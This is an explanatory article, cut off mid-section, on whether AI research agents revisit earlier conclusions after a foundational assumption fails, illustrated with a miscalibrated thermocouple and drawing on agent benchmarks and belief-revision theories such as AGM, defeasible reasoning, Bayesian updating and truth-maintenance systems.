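# Do AI research agents revisit old conclusions when a foundational assumption falls?

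## What it means to reopen a conclusion

An AI research agent is an AI system, usually a language model with tools, that plans and runs investigations and reports conclusions with little human direction. Some agents work only in software, searching the literature, writing code, analysing data and drafting papers. Others send instructions to laboratory equipment and read the results. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the idea to Adam, a robotic system of the 2000s that chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes and adjusted the probabilities of rival hypotheses as results came in.

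Every investigation relies on assumptions, such as that an instrument is accurate, a dataset is clean, or a published finding holds. An agent that works for days or months draws conclusions from these assumptions, then draws further conclusions from those. Sometimes an assumption turns out to be false after the agent has moved on. A careful human scientist would work out which results it affects and re-examine only those. Whether AI agents do the same depends partly on what they keep from their earlier work.

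### What an agent carries forward

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. In the loop that *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes, the scaffold formats a prompt, passes the model's requests to the right tool, appends the results to the conversation history, and repeats until a stopping condition is met.

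A model can only take in a limited amount of history at once, so agents on long projects also keep written records. In *LabBook*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches for better computer programs and keeps two records. One is a complete log of every program it has tried, with the test results, which the agent can add to but not delete from. The other is a short notebook that the agent rewrites at every step to record the idea behind each approach, the details that mattered and the lesson learned. Before each new attempt, the agent reads the notebook and can look up at most five items in the log. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments*, Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues (2026) gave their agent a more structured set of files. A state document lists the supported conclusions and open uncertainties, with links to the notes and data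 behind them, and the agent rereads it at every call.

In both designs, the agent mostly works from a summary. Once a conclusion is in the summary, later work starts from that conclusion, and the agent has no routine reason to go back to the measurements that supported it.

### A thermocouple that reads 40 degrees high

Suppose an agent is comparing catalysts for a chemical reaction. It heats each one in a small reactor, reads the temperature from a thermocouple (an electrical temperature sensor) and measures how fast the product forms. It assumes that the thermocouple is accurate. Call this assumption A. After two weeks its files contain the following:

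- C1: catalyst X is the best at 300 degrees. This rests on runs in which the thermocouple read 300, and so on A.
- C2: catalyst Y degrades with use. Y's output fell over a series of runs at a steady reading of 300, which points to degradation only if the true temperature was steady too. Separately, microscope images taken before and after show that Y's metal particles have clumped together.
- C3: the supplier's raw material is as pure as the label states. A chemical assay supports this, and the thermocouple plays no part in it.
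- C4: a model that predicts output from temperature. The agent fitted it to the results behind C1 and uses it to choose new runs.

There was also a catalyst Z, which the agent dropped after one poor run at a reading of 300.

Then the agent checks the thermocouple against a reference and finds that it reads 40 degrees high, so every run recorded at 300 took place at 260. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that run physical experiments, distinguishes the commanded, realised and observed conditions of an experiment. Here the commanded and observed temperatures were both 300, but the realised temperature was 260.

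C1 needs re-evaluation. The runs behind it are still good evidence about how the catalysts rank at 260 degrees, but that ranking can change between 260 and 300. Reaction rates roughly follow the Arrhenius equation, k = k₀·exp(−E/RT), where T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant and E is an energy barrier that differs from catalyst to catalyst. Going from 260 to 300 degrees multiplies the rate by about 2.6 if E is 60 kilojoules per mole and by about 6.6 if E is 120. If X has the lower barrier and Z the higher one, and X was twice as fast as Z at a true 260, then Z is nearly 30% faster than X at a true 300.

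So the agent should also reopen its rejection of Z, since it has never tested Z at the relevant temperature. This is the easiest conclusion to miss, because an agent's files tend to leave out rejected candidates. Yuan and colleagues point out that in the usual evolutionary search methods, where a few successful attempts seed the next round, an unselected attempt can disappear from the agent's view. C1 also depends on the rejection, because "best" means best among the remaining candidates, so recalculating C1 for only those candidates is not enough.

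C4 also needs re-evaluation because it depends on the results behind C1, which carry the fault, even though nothing in the model mentions a thermocouple. C2 stands because the microscope images show the damage whatever the temperature was. If the agent had written "Y degrades at 300 degrees", it would have to remove the temperature. This kind of support is valuable because, according to King, agreement between methods that fail in different ways is stronger evidence than repeated agreement from one automated pipeline. C3 needs no re-evaluation, and repeating the assay would waste material.

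Some of the repair may need no new experiments. If the error was a constant 40 degrees, the agent can subtract 40 from every reading in the log and refit C4. Any old runs with a reading of 340 were actually at 300, and they may restore C1 unchanged. If the error grew over the two weeks, the correction differs from day to day, and some runs may be impossible to correct.

Testing laboratories run by people have a procedure for this situation, set out in *Meeting test method requirements for equipment out of calibration*, guidance from NATA, the Australian body that accredits laboratories. The laboratory stops issuing the affected reports, recalibrates or replaces the instrument, and analyses how much the error could have changed its results. It reissues the reports with an explanation of the fault if the effect is minimal, and withdraws them if the error would change the results. The procedure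 covers reports of tests that used the instrument, which are one step away from it, while C4 is two steps away.

Isogawa and colleagues observed a case close to the thermocouple one in a real laboratory. Their agent was studying single atomic defects in diamond, which work as tiny magnetic sensors. It had to find the microwave frequency at which a defect responds, and it interpreted later signals relative to that value. It took the value from the lowest point it had sampled, which could leave a small error. Using that value, it concluded that its data supported neither a reliable figure for how long the sensor's signal lasts nor the presence of a carbon-13 nucleus nearby. After the measurements were over, a human advised it to consider a leftover calibration offset. Without taking new data, the agent reanalysed the final run, found that a model with shifted frequencies fitted better, and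 now judged a nearby carbon-13 nucleus plausible, provided the offset was real. The conclusion it revised was a negative one, like the rejection of Z.

### Losing support is different from being false

When the thermocouple fails its check, the agent learns that A is false. C1 may still be true, since X may well be the best catalyst at 300 degrees, but the agent no longer has a good reason to say so.

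Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, state the distinction formally. Let E₀ be the initial evidence and R the withdrawn part. A conclusion stays justified only if the remaining evidence, E₁ = E₀ \ R, supports it. Withdrawing a statement Q only removes it from the premises, whereas adding not-Q while Q is still there creates a contradiction, which needs a different repair. Formal theories of belief change also separate the two operations.

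Reopening a conclusion requires little in the simplest case, as one of Park and colleagues' test items shows. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. If B loses priority, B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. Park and colleagues call this an answer-preserving case. If B had scored 6, the right answer would have changed to A, making it an answer-changing case. Some of the language models they tested seem to have treated the loss of priority as a disqualification and chosen between the other two candidates.

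Philosophers draw a related distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters, terms that McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, credits to John Pollock. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater leaves the old grounds in place but stops them from justifying the conclusion. The bad thermocouple only undercuts C1, whereas a run at a true 300 degrees in which another catalyst beat X would rebut it.

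### Four abilities

To respond well in the thermocouple case, an agent must be able to record what depends on what, notice that an assumption has failed, find the conclusions that depend on it, and reassess each one. An agent can have some of these abilities without the others.

An agent has to record which assumptions each claim depends on early, before anyone knows which assumption will fail. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) distinguishes explicit dependence, where a derived claim is recorded with the assumption behind it, from implicit influence, where the assumption has shaped later work but the link is unrecorded. Deleting the sentence "the thermocouple is accurate" from the agent's notes would not correct C4, because its fitted numbers already contain the error. Two common ways to make agents more careful are to have them criticise their own output and to have them explore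 several lines of reasoning. According to *DeepRewind* (2026), neither explicitly tracks which claims depend on an earlier commitment.

Noticing is also hard because a miscalibrated instrument returns ordinary numbers, and an odd result always has several possible causes. King lists the hypothesis, the auxiliary assumptions, the procedure, the instrument, the sample, the analysis and chance. Isogawa and colleagues tested noticing on its own. They gave three language models the project files as they stood after each of five measurements in the diamond experiment, for 1,200 runs in all, and counted how often a model suggested that the calibration might be off. GPT-5.4 did so in 7% to 20% of runs, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16% to 55%. A run passed as soon as the model named the possible cause, so the results don't show what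 the models would have done next.

To find the dependents, the agent has to follow the chain from A to C1 and on to C4, and also recognize which conclusions the chain does not reach. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tests this with long invented case files in which an event, such as a break in the custody of a forensic sample, voids a piece of evidence. The agent must tell which conclusions collapse and which survive on independent support. Accuracy across the whole benchmark was 54.6% when the researchers replaced the written case file with the full map of dependencies, and at most 22.4% for any system working from the text. A complete map therefore helps a great deal, but an agent still has to reason correctly over it.

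Reopening a conclusion means judging it again on the evidence that is left. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gave agents real biological datasets, some with planted defects, and found that agents that recognised a limitation did not always reflect it in their conclusions. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes the same gap in agents' reviews of their own research. In 82.5% of analyses, the agents diagnosed a critical problem but did not revise the conclusion.

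### Two opposite errors

An agent can err by keeping a stale conclusion or by over-retracting. A stale conclusion is one that the agent still treats as current after it has lost its support. If the agent corrects the thermocouple but keeps using the model in C4, the old error will keep affecting the choice of new experiments. Over-retraction is giving up a conclusion that the remaining evidence still justifies. An agent that throws out C2 along with C1 discards good microscopy, and one that throws out C3 discards a conclusion that never depended on the thermocouple. King also warns that an AI scientist should not let a local failure spread indiscriminately through everything it believes.

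Reducing one of these two errors can increase the other, so a test needs to check for both. If it checks only for stale conclusions, an agent that abandons every past conclusion at the first sign of trouble will get full marks. If it checks only for over-retraction, so will an agent that never abandons any. Park and colleagues test for both errors with paired cases, where the answer should sometimes change and sometimes stay the same. Huang and colleagues do so by mixing matched clean datasets with the defective ones, and agents in their test lost marks for rejecting sound data.

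Over-retraction can still be sensible for an agent with poor records. If it cannot tell which of its results used the faulty thermocouple, rerunning all of them may be better than trusting one that is wrong. Longer projects take more work to rerun, and starting again may not be feasible for an agent that has already done months of work.

### Finished conclusions and hypotheses under test

Reopening a finished conclusion differs from revising a hypothesis under test. If an agent is still testing whether X is the best catalyst and a new run shows X doing badly, the result bears directly on the hypothesis, and the agent only has to take it seriously. To reopen a finished conclusion, the agent must first recognize that new information affects it. For example, the agent might learn that a thermocouple reads 40 degrees high, with no mention of a catalyst. C1 may be two weeks old and survive only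 as a line in a summary, so the agent has to recognize the connection itself.

Most studies of research agents measure only whether agents revise the hypotheses they are testing. Ríos-García and colleagues, for example, examined how agents handle evidence within single runs, and found that contrary evidence led to a change of belief in 26% of them. That is discouraging, though their models date from 2025 or earlier and the evidence about reopening is indirect. An agent that ignores a result it has just obtained seems unlikely to look for old conclusions to doubt, but an agent that handles new results well could still leave C4 in use for months. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reran experiments and added checks when criticised, but never went back on the approach of a whole project, which shows that an agent can respond well to new evidence without reopening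 old conclusions.

The case files of Moharir and colleagues are closer to the thermocouple example, because the conclusions are already in place when the evidence fails. But the agent being tested did not draw those conclusions, which come with the file, and has built no work of its own on them.

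## What theories of belief change require

Logicians and philosophers have worked out in some detail how a reasoner should change its other beliefs when it gives one up. Their theories describe ideal reasoners, so they provide a standard for judging a language model but cannot predict what it will do. The theories differ on the thermocouple case. The best-known one allows an agent to stop trusting its thermocouple and still believe C1, that catalyst X is the best at 300 degrees.

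### The AGM theory

That theory dates from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and goes by their initials, AGM. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences K, the belief set, with K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all logical consequences of K. No real reasoner has worked out every consequence of what it believes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the philosopher Isaac Levi therefore took K to be everything an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has thought of it.

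An agent can change K in three ways:

- Expansion, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), adds the sentence p and whatever now follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Contraction is the formal counterpart of support withdrawal. *The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives the example of a malfunctioning measuring instrument. When we discover the malfunction, we learn that our reasons for some beliefs are invalid, so we must give those beliefs up.

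The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. To come to believe p, an agent first stops believing not-p and then adds p. When the catalyst agent learns that its thermocouple is inaccurate, it revises by not-A, so it first contracts by A, and that contraction determines what happens to C1.

Contraction is the difficult operation, because there is usually more than one way to do it. An agent that believes p and believes q, and must give up "p and q", can drop either one, and logic does not favour one over the other. AGM therefore lays down conditions that any reasonable contraction should meet:

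- Closure: K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p). The result is again a belief set.
- Success: if p is not a logical truth, then p ∉ K ÷ p. The agent really does stop believing p.
- Inclusion: K ÷ p ⊆ K. Nothing new comes in.
- Vacuity: if p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K. Giving up something the agent never believed changes nothing.
- Extensionality: if p and q are logically equivalent, then K ÷ p = K ÷ q. The wording of p makes no difference.
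- Recovery: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. If the agent gives up p and then accepts it again, all its old beliefs come back.

An agent could satisfy the first five by discarding every belief except logical truths whenever it had to give one up. Recovery is meant to prevent this, and it is the most disputed of the six.

An AGM contraction starts from the largest subsets of K that do not imply p, written K ⊥ p. A selection function γ picks the best of these, and the agent keeps only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share, so K ÷ p = ⋂γ(K ⊥ p). Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that the operations built this way are exactly those that satisfy the six conditions.

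The choice of γ matters a great deal, and *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision* (Nebel, 1989) works through the two extremes. If γ always selects every candidate, an agent that learns something contrary to its beliefs ends up believing only the new sentence and its consequences. The catalyst agent would lose even its belief that its raw material is pure. If γ always selects a single candidate, the same revision leaves the agent with a definite opinion on every question its language can express, including ones it had never considered.

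### Whether a conclusion goes with its premise

Gärdenfors proposed to guide the choice of which beliefs to give up by epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry. The notation p < q means that q is more entrenched than p. When the agent gives up p, and p is not a logical truth, it keeps a belief q exactly when p < (p ∨ q).

Suppose an agent believes A and "if A then C", derives C, and later gives up A. By the rule, C stays if "A or C" is more entrenched than A. The ordering also makes a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its weaker part, and A is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "A or C" and "A or not-C". So the agent keeps C if "A or C" (C holds even if A fails) is more entrenched than "A or not-C" (C holds only if A does).

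Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, retells an example from Gärdenfors. An agent believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and hence that Oscar is wearing his hat. When the agent gives up the belief about the rain, it also gives up the belief about the hat if rain is Oscar's only reason to wear one, but keeps that belief if Oscar wears his hat in all weather.

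AGM thus gives the right answer if the entrenchment ordering is right, but it does not supply the ordering. Its general preference for small changes also favours keeping C. Nebel gives an example close to the thermocouple. We believe that a device is working and that a working device gives 5 volts, so we conclude that the output is 5 volts. If we then learn that the device is defective, we would like to drop the belief about the voltage. But that belief does not contradict the defect, so a theory that keeps as many old beliefs as possible will probably keep it.

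The answer is firmer for a belief base, which is a set of sentences that does not include all its own consequences. Its members are the beliefs that the agent holds independently of any others. Everything else the agent believes is derived from the base and is lost when the base no longer implies it. If the base is {A, if A then C}, removing A leaves only "if A then C", which does not imply C, so the agent also gives up C.

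Two agents with the same beliefs can react differently to the same new information because their bases differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, whereas Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favour, but Bob now expects her not to. The agent that reasons from A to C is a third case.

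| Base | What remains after the agent learns not-A | View of C |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | C, not-A | Still believes C |
| A, "if A then C" | "If A then C", not-A | No opinion |
| A, "C if and only if A" | "C if and only if A", not-A | Believes C is false |

The agent should have no opinion on C1, at least until it has looked at its remaining evidence. An agent that stores "C if and only if A" treats a loss of support for C as disproof, much like the language models that ruled out a candidate who had only lost priority. If the agent instead stores A and C separately, it keeps believing C after A falls.

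Research agents that work from a summary risk keeping a conclusion after the assumption behind it has been dropped. Once conclusion C1 has its own line in the notes, a belief base treats it as a starting point, so removing assumption A does not remove C1. The theory drops derived conclusions only if the agent has stored them separately from its starting points or marked them as derived.

Belief bases also handle alternative support without any special rule. If the base supports C2 through both the thermocouple runs and the microscope images, C2 still follows after A is removed.

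### The dispute over recovery

Recovery often gives the right result. Suppose the catalyst agent finds that its reference thermometer was faulty and the thermocouple was accurate. It should then get C1 back, and under AGM it does, because contraction by A always leaves "if A then C1" in place.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes cases where recovery gives the wrong result. A reader believes a book that says Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, and the reader stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source says that she did have a child. Recovery now requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the novel was the only evidence for either. This happens because the contraction had to keep conditionals such as "if she had a child, she had a son", which the reader had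 no independent reason to believe.

Contraction on belief bases need not satisfy recovery. If the base lists only "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", the agent drops both, and no such conditional remains. A different condition, relevance, prevents needless losses by allowing the agent to drop a sentence from the base only if that sentence helps to imply what the agent is giving up.

Attempts to do without recovery while keeping logically closed belief sets have been less successful. Severe withdrawal, one of the more plausible attempts, implies that for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other too. If a scholar could give up her belief about where her car is parked and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then giving up the belief about Shakespeare would make her lose the one about her car. The encyclopedia, revised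 in July 2026, still lists finding a plausible contraction without recovery for logically closed belief sets as an open problem.

### Reasons or coherence

These technical choices reflect an older disagreement about whether the origin of a belief matters. On the foundations view, as Doyle sets it out, an agent should hold a derived belief if and only if it has at least one non-circular argument for it from basic beliefs. So the agent keeps the belief if one argument fails but another remains, and drops it when the last one fails. On the coherence view, an agent should hold a belief as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs, regardless of how the agent acquired it.

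AGM usually counts as a coherence theory. Truth-maintenance systems, programs that store the justification of each belief, are the standard example of foundations theories. Belief bases are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against equating them with the foundations view, because a coherentist would also deny independent standing to a belief like "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France".

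The philosopher Gilbert Harman made the best-known case against the foundations view in the book *Change in View* (1986). Feldman (1989), reviewing it, reports the argument, which runs as follows:

1. A foundations theory requires people to keep track of their original justifications, and to give up any belief for which they lack an adequate one.
2. People generally cannot remember their justifications.
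3. They should not try to, because that would clutter their minds with information they do not need.
4. So the theory tells people to give up most of what they believe, which is implausible.

Harman concludes that people should give up a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

The second premise draws on psychological experiments, including work on belief perseverance, people's tendency to keep beliefs after the evidence for them is gone. In a typical experiment, people receive scores on a task, learn afterwards that the scores were invented, and still judge their ability partly by them. According to Doyle's summary of the findings Harman relied on, people rarely remember the reasons for their beliefs and often keep a belief after its original basis has been completely destroyed. In Harman's interpretation, people do not record how their beliefs support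 one another, so they cannot tell when new evidence undermines an old belief.

These experiments are good evidence about human memory but weak evidence about how anyone ought to reason. Someone who keeps trusting a score after learning it was invented is making a mistake, even if most people would do the same. Doyle adds that a reasoning program can be useful without imitating human psychology, and that people may prefer one that reasons differently if it does better than they would.

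Harman would also have the catalyst agent give up C1 if it remembers that C1 depended on the thermocouple and knows that the thermocouple was wrong, because it then believes that its reasons for C1 were no good. His view differs from a strict foundations theory when the agent no longer remembers what C1 depended on and has only the line "X is the best at 300 degrees". Harman lets the agent keep that belief, while a strict foundations theory requires the agent to drop it even if nothing has gone wrong.

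Feldman defends a position in between, that people can acquire a new justification for a belief after forgetting the original one. He no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him. A belief that next Sunday will be sunny is unjustified if the person has neither a forecast nor a record of being right about such things. An agent could likewise trust an old line in its notes because its notes are usually right. But once it learns that an instrument was wrong for two weeks, that reason becomes much weaker for anything it wrote in those weeks, and it would have to find out which lines the instrument affected.

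### Does it cost too much to keep reasons?

Harman's third premise is about the effort of keeping track of where beliefs came from, and Gärdenfors made the same point. In the passages Doyle quotes, Gärdenfors argues that this takes extreme effort and brings far smaller benefits, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Most beliefs will therefore stay justified whether or not anyone keeps records.

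Storage is now a small part of the burden for a machine. A research agent can keep every measurement, program and message from a project, and some already do. Working out the consequences of a change is also feasible. According to Doyle, if all the reasons in a truth-maintenance system have the simple form "if these beliefs hold, so does that one", the time needed grows, in the worst case, with the cube of the number of beliefs. For a thousand beliefs, that is about a billion elementary steps, which takes a computer seconds. If some reasons also depend on the absence of a belief, the time can grow exponentially.

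Recording reasons poses two other difficulties. The agent has to identify its reasons when it draws a conclusion, including assumptions so ordinary that it would normally leave them unstated, and writing them down takes time and computation. It also has to find the right entry later, and a complete record can overwhelm a language model, much as Harman feared that reasons would clutter a human mind. This is a reason to keep the record outside the model and retrieve only the relevant parts.

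The claim that justifications rarely fail is harder to assess. It may well be true of any single assumption in a well-run project, but research conclusions often share an instrument or a dataset, so one failure can affect dozens of them. A record of justifications could therefore be worth keeping even if the agent uses it only once.

Doyle also disputes that ranking beliefs by entrenchment takes less computation than recording the reasons for them. If the ranking is to replace reasons, the agent must update it whenever it makes a new inference, which should take roughly as much computation as updating the reasons. Even with a ranking that never changes, revision can take time exponential in the size of the belief base. The person or program supplying the information would also find it easier to report "I inferred this from that" than to re-rank every belief.

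Gärdenfors also argued that entrenchment makes stored reasons unnecessary because one can derive them from the ordering. On the definition he discussed, one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first always means losing the second. Doyle points out that this definition fails when a belief has two independent supports, because the belief can be kept without either one, so neither counts as a reason for it. By this definition, neither the temperature-controlled runs nor the microscope images would be a reason to believe that catalyst Y degrades. Yet the agent needs to know about both to see that C2 survives.

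Doyle concludes that the two approaches have more in common than their defenders thought. Both make minimal changes, and both can treat different beliefs as basic for different purposes. A foundations system can even reproduce Harman's conservatism by giving each belief a default reason that holds until someone challenges the belief directly. In *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, del Val (1994) went further and proved the two theories mathematically equivalent. The proof does not make them equally practical. An agent still has to store either reasons or an ordering that serves the same purpose, so a list of conclusions alone is not enough.

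### Undercutting defeat

Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, raise a more basic objection to AGM. They argue that no theory can get belief revision right if it considers only what an agent believes and how those beliefs are logically related. It must also account for the arguments behind the beliefs. Most of these arguments are defeasible, meaning that new information can undermine them without showing that their premises were false.

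Their example is an object that looks red, which is a defeasible reason to believe that it is red. Learning that red lights are shining on it undercuts that reason without rebutting the conclusion, because red things also look red in red light.

AGM handles this case badly because it requires an agent that has never stated its assumption to keep the stale conclusion. Under one of its postulates for revision, if ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p, so an agent that learns something consistent with its beliefs should add it and remove nothing. "Red lights illuminate the object" is consistent with "the object is red", so an agent with no earlier belief about the lighting must go on believing that the object is red. The catalyst agent would be in the same position if its beliefs included the thermocouple readings and C1 but nothing about the true temperatures or the thermocouple's accuracy. News of a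 40-degree error would contradict none of those beliefs, so the agent would have to keep C1.

Pollock and Gillies propose representing an agent's state as an inference graph. Its nodes are conclusions, and its links show which conclusions support or defeat which others. New information comes in as an argument, and the agent recalculates which conclusions remain undefeated. An argument is only as strong as its weakest step. When several undefeated arguments support a conclusion, the strongest one determines how well justified it is.

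The graph has to include conclusions that the agent does not accept. Suppose Smith and Jones are equally reliable, and each says that the other is a liar. The two accusations defeat each other, so we should believe neither. If Smith then says that it is raining, we should not believe that either, because Jones's accusation, though defeated, still gives us reason to doubt Smith. An agent that recorded only its accepted beliefs would have lost Jones's accusation and would believe that it is raining. Similarly, the agent can reconsider its rejection of catalyst Z only if it has kept the argument for Z.

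This theory requires a lot of an agent. Pollock implemented it in a working program, OSCAR, but his and Gillies's account of revision describes what would be justified after all possible reasoning, and they say no agent can reach that point. Someone must also supply the defeaters. For example, the graph can show that red light undercuts an inference from colour only if the agent knows how red light affects the way things look.

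### Why some Bayesian updates cannot be undone

Bayesian theories replace all-or-nothing belief with probabilities, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Weisberg's *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009) shows that under the usual updating rules, doubt about an instrument may not lower the probability of whatever depended on it.

Under the simplest rule, strict conditionalization, an agent that learns E should replace each probability p(H) with p(H | E), the old probability of H given E. This makes E certain, and no later update by the same rule can lower its probability. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence. Experience changes the probabilities of a set of exclusive alternatives Eᵢ from p(Eᵢ) to q(Eᵢ), and every other probability follows from q(H) = Σᵢ p(H | Eᵢ) q(Eᵢ). The agent keeps its old probability of H given each alternative and changes only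 how much weight each alternative gets.

In Weisberg's example, someone sees a jellybean that looks red, then notices that the lights are tinted red. The thermocouple case is similar, and we can assign probabilities to it. Let E be "the reactor is at 300 degrees" and F be "the thermocouple is broken, and its readings have nothing to do with the temperature". Before the agent looks at the reading, E has a probability of 0.1 and F has a probability of 0.05. They are independent, because a broken thermocouple is not by itself evidence of how hot the reactor is. The reading then raises the probability of E to 0.9.

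E is the claim that the reactor is at 300 degrees, and F is the claim that the thermocouple is broken. When the agent uses Jeffrey's rule to set the probability of E to 0.9, the probabilities of F given E and of F given not-E both stay at 0.05. The probability that both E and F are true is therefore 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the probability of E given F is 0.045 / 0.05 = 0.9. So when the agent discovers that the thermocouple is broken, it remains 90% confident that the reactor is at 300 degrees. Weisberg proves more generally that if F is independent of E before such an update, it is independent of E afterwards, so learning F cannot undo the update's effect on the probability of E.

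The agent avoids this if it treats the reading itself as evidence and includes the possible fault in its model. Let R be "the thermocouple shows 300". Suppose a working thermocouple shows 300 with probability 0.9 when the reactor is at 300 and 0.01 when it is not, while a broken one shows 300 with probability 0.1 either way. Conditionalizing on R now raises the probability of E from 0.1 to about 0.87. If the agent then learns F, the probability of E falls back to 0.1.

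Several replies to Weisberg take this line. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, argues that the problem arises only because the example gives the agent no information about what changed its mind. An agent that doesn't know the change came from looking has no reason to reverse it on learning that looking was unreliable. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong set of alternatives, and that later defeaters work as they should with a suitable set. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, argues that conditionalization is only part of the Bayesian account. Experience first changes some probabilities directly, and that step can create the missing connection between E and F.

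Weisberg answers the simplest repair by arguing that any evidence can have its own defeater. Someone who retreats to "the jellybean looks red" may hear from a neurology lab that they misjudge their own colour experiences. Likewise, a fault in the logging software could make the catalyst agent wrong that the thermocouple showed 300. *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* (Gallow, 2014) therefore proposes a new rule, in which what someone learns from an experience depends on their background theories. Huber replies that this rule is a special case of Jeffrey's.

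The philosophical dispute is mainly about whether the rule is wrong or people misapply it. For a research agent, the practical consequence is much the same. If it has kept only "C1, 90% confident", it cannot work out how confident to be without the thermocouple. If it has kept the readings, it can build a new model that includes the thermocouple fault and recalculate the probability from the start, even though it never considered the fault at the time.

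### Which assumption failed?

So far the agent has known that A was the problem, but often it knows only that a prediction failed. The physicist Pierre Duhem observed that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction from it requires further assumptions. If hypothesis H and assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply a result O, and O does not occur, it follows only that H or at least one of the assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem.

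In AGM's terms, the agent has to give up a conjunction, and two further postulates constrain how it does so. The first, (K ÷ p) ∩ (K ÷ q) ⊆ K ÷ (p ∧ q), requires the agent to keep any belief that it would keep both when giving up p alone and when giving up q alone. The second is that if p ∉ K ÷ (p ∧ q), then K ÷ (p ∧ q) ⊆ K ÷ p. This means that if the agent gives up the conjunction by dropping p, it also loses every belief it would lose by giving up p alone. Neither postulate determines whether the agent drops p or q, which again depends on entrenchment.

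Entrenchment can protect the wrong beliefs. Gärdenfors proposed protecting beliefs with great explanatory power, so that laws of nature outlast single observations, which is often sensible. But an agent that prefers small changes will also hold on to an assumption longer the more conclusions it supports. Harman, according to Feldman, measures the size of a change by counting the explicit beliefs added and dropped. By that count, dismissing one odd run as a fluke is a smaller change for the catalyst agent than doubting the thermocouple, which would also mean dropping C1, the fitted model C4 and the rejection of Z. Doyle notes that the other common guides, such as how recent, specific or authoritative a belief is, can conflict, and thinks it unlikely that there is always a rational way to combine them.

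Probabilities offer a better way to decide how much a failed prediction should count against each belief behind it. Suppose the agent gives hypothesis H a probability of 0.9 and the thermocouple's accuracy, A, a probability of 0.95, independently. If both are true, the prediction will succeed. Otherwise it fails half the time. After one failure, the probability of H drops to 0.31 and that of A only to 0.66, so the failure counts mostly against the hypothesis. Now a prediction from an unrelated hypothesis, which also had a probability of 0.9 and relied on the same thermocouple, fails too. A drops to 0.16, and H rises back to 0.76. The agent had good reason to doubt H after the first failure, and the second is good reason to reconsider that judgement. The agent can do so only if its model includes A and records that both predictions relied on it.

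A direct check, such as comparing the thermocouple with a reference, is quicker, but it relies on the reference being accurate. Standard AGM doesn't allow for a faulty reference, because its success postulate for revision, p ∈ K * p, requires the agent to accept every new claim it receives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes variants without this requirement. In semi-revision, for example, the agent accepts a claim that contradicts its beliefs only if the claim has more epistemic value than the beliefs it would displace. The catalyst agent could then reject a bad calibration check, but it could also reject a good one to protect two weeks of results.

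## How truth-maintenance systems track assumptions

Programs that store the reasons for their beliefs date from the 1970s. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes such a program, which analysed electronic circuits. With each fact it deduced, the program stored a justification naming the earlier facts and the rule it had used. Users could read the justifications to follow the analysis, and the program used them to work out which facts still held when it tried a different hypothesis.

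Doyle, then a master's student at MIT, turned the idea into a separate module that any reasoning program could use, and published it in 1979 as a truth-maintenance system. In the survey *Truth Maintenance* (1990), McAllester considers the idea of a separate module more important than any particular algorithm. The reasoning program, here the research agent, draws conclusions from data and reports each inference to the module, which determines which conclusions currently have support. The module treats statements as symbols without meaning, so it connects "the thermocouple is accurate" to "catalyst X is the best at 300 degrees" only if the agent has reported a connection.

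### Justifications and labels

In the 1979 system, each statement is a node, labelled IN if it currently has support and OUT if it has none. OUT does not mean false, so an agent needs a separate node for not-A to record that A is false.

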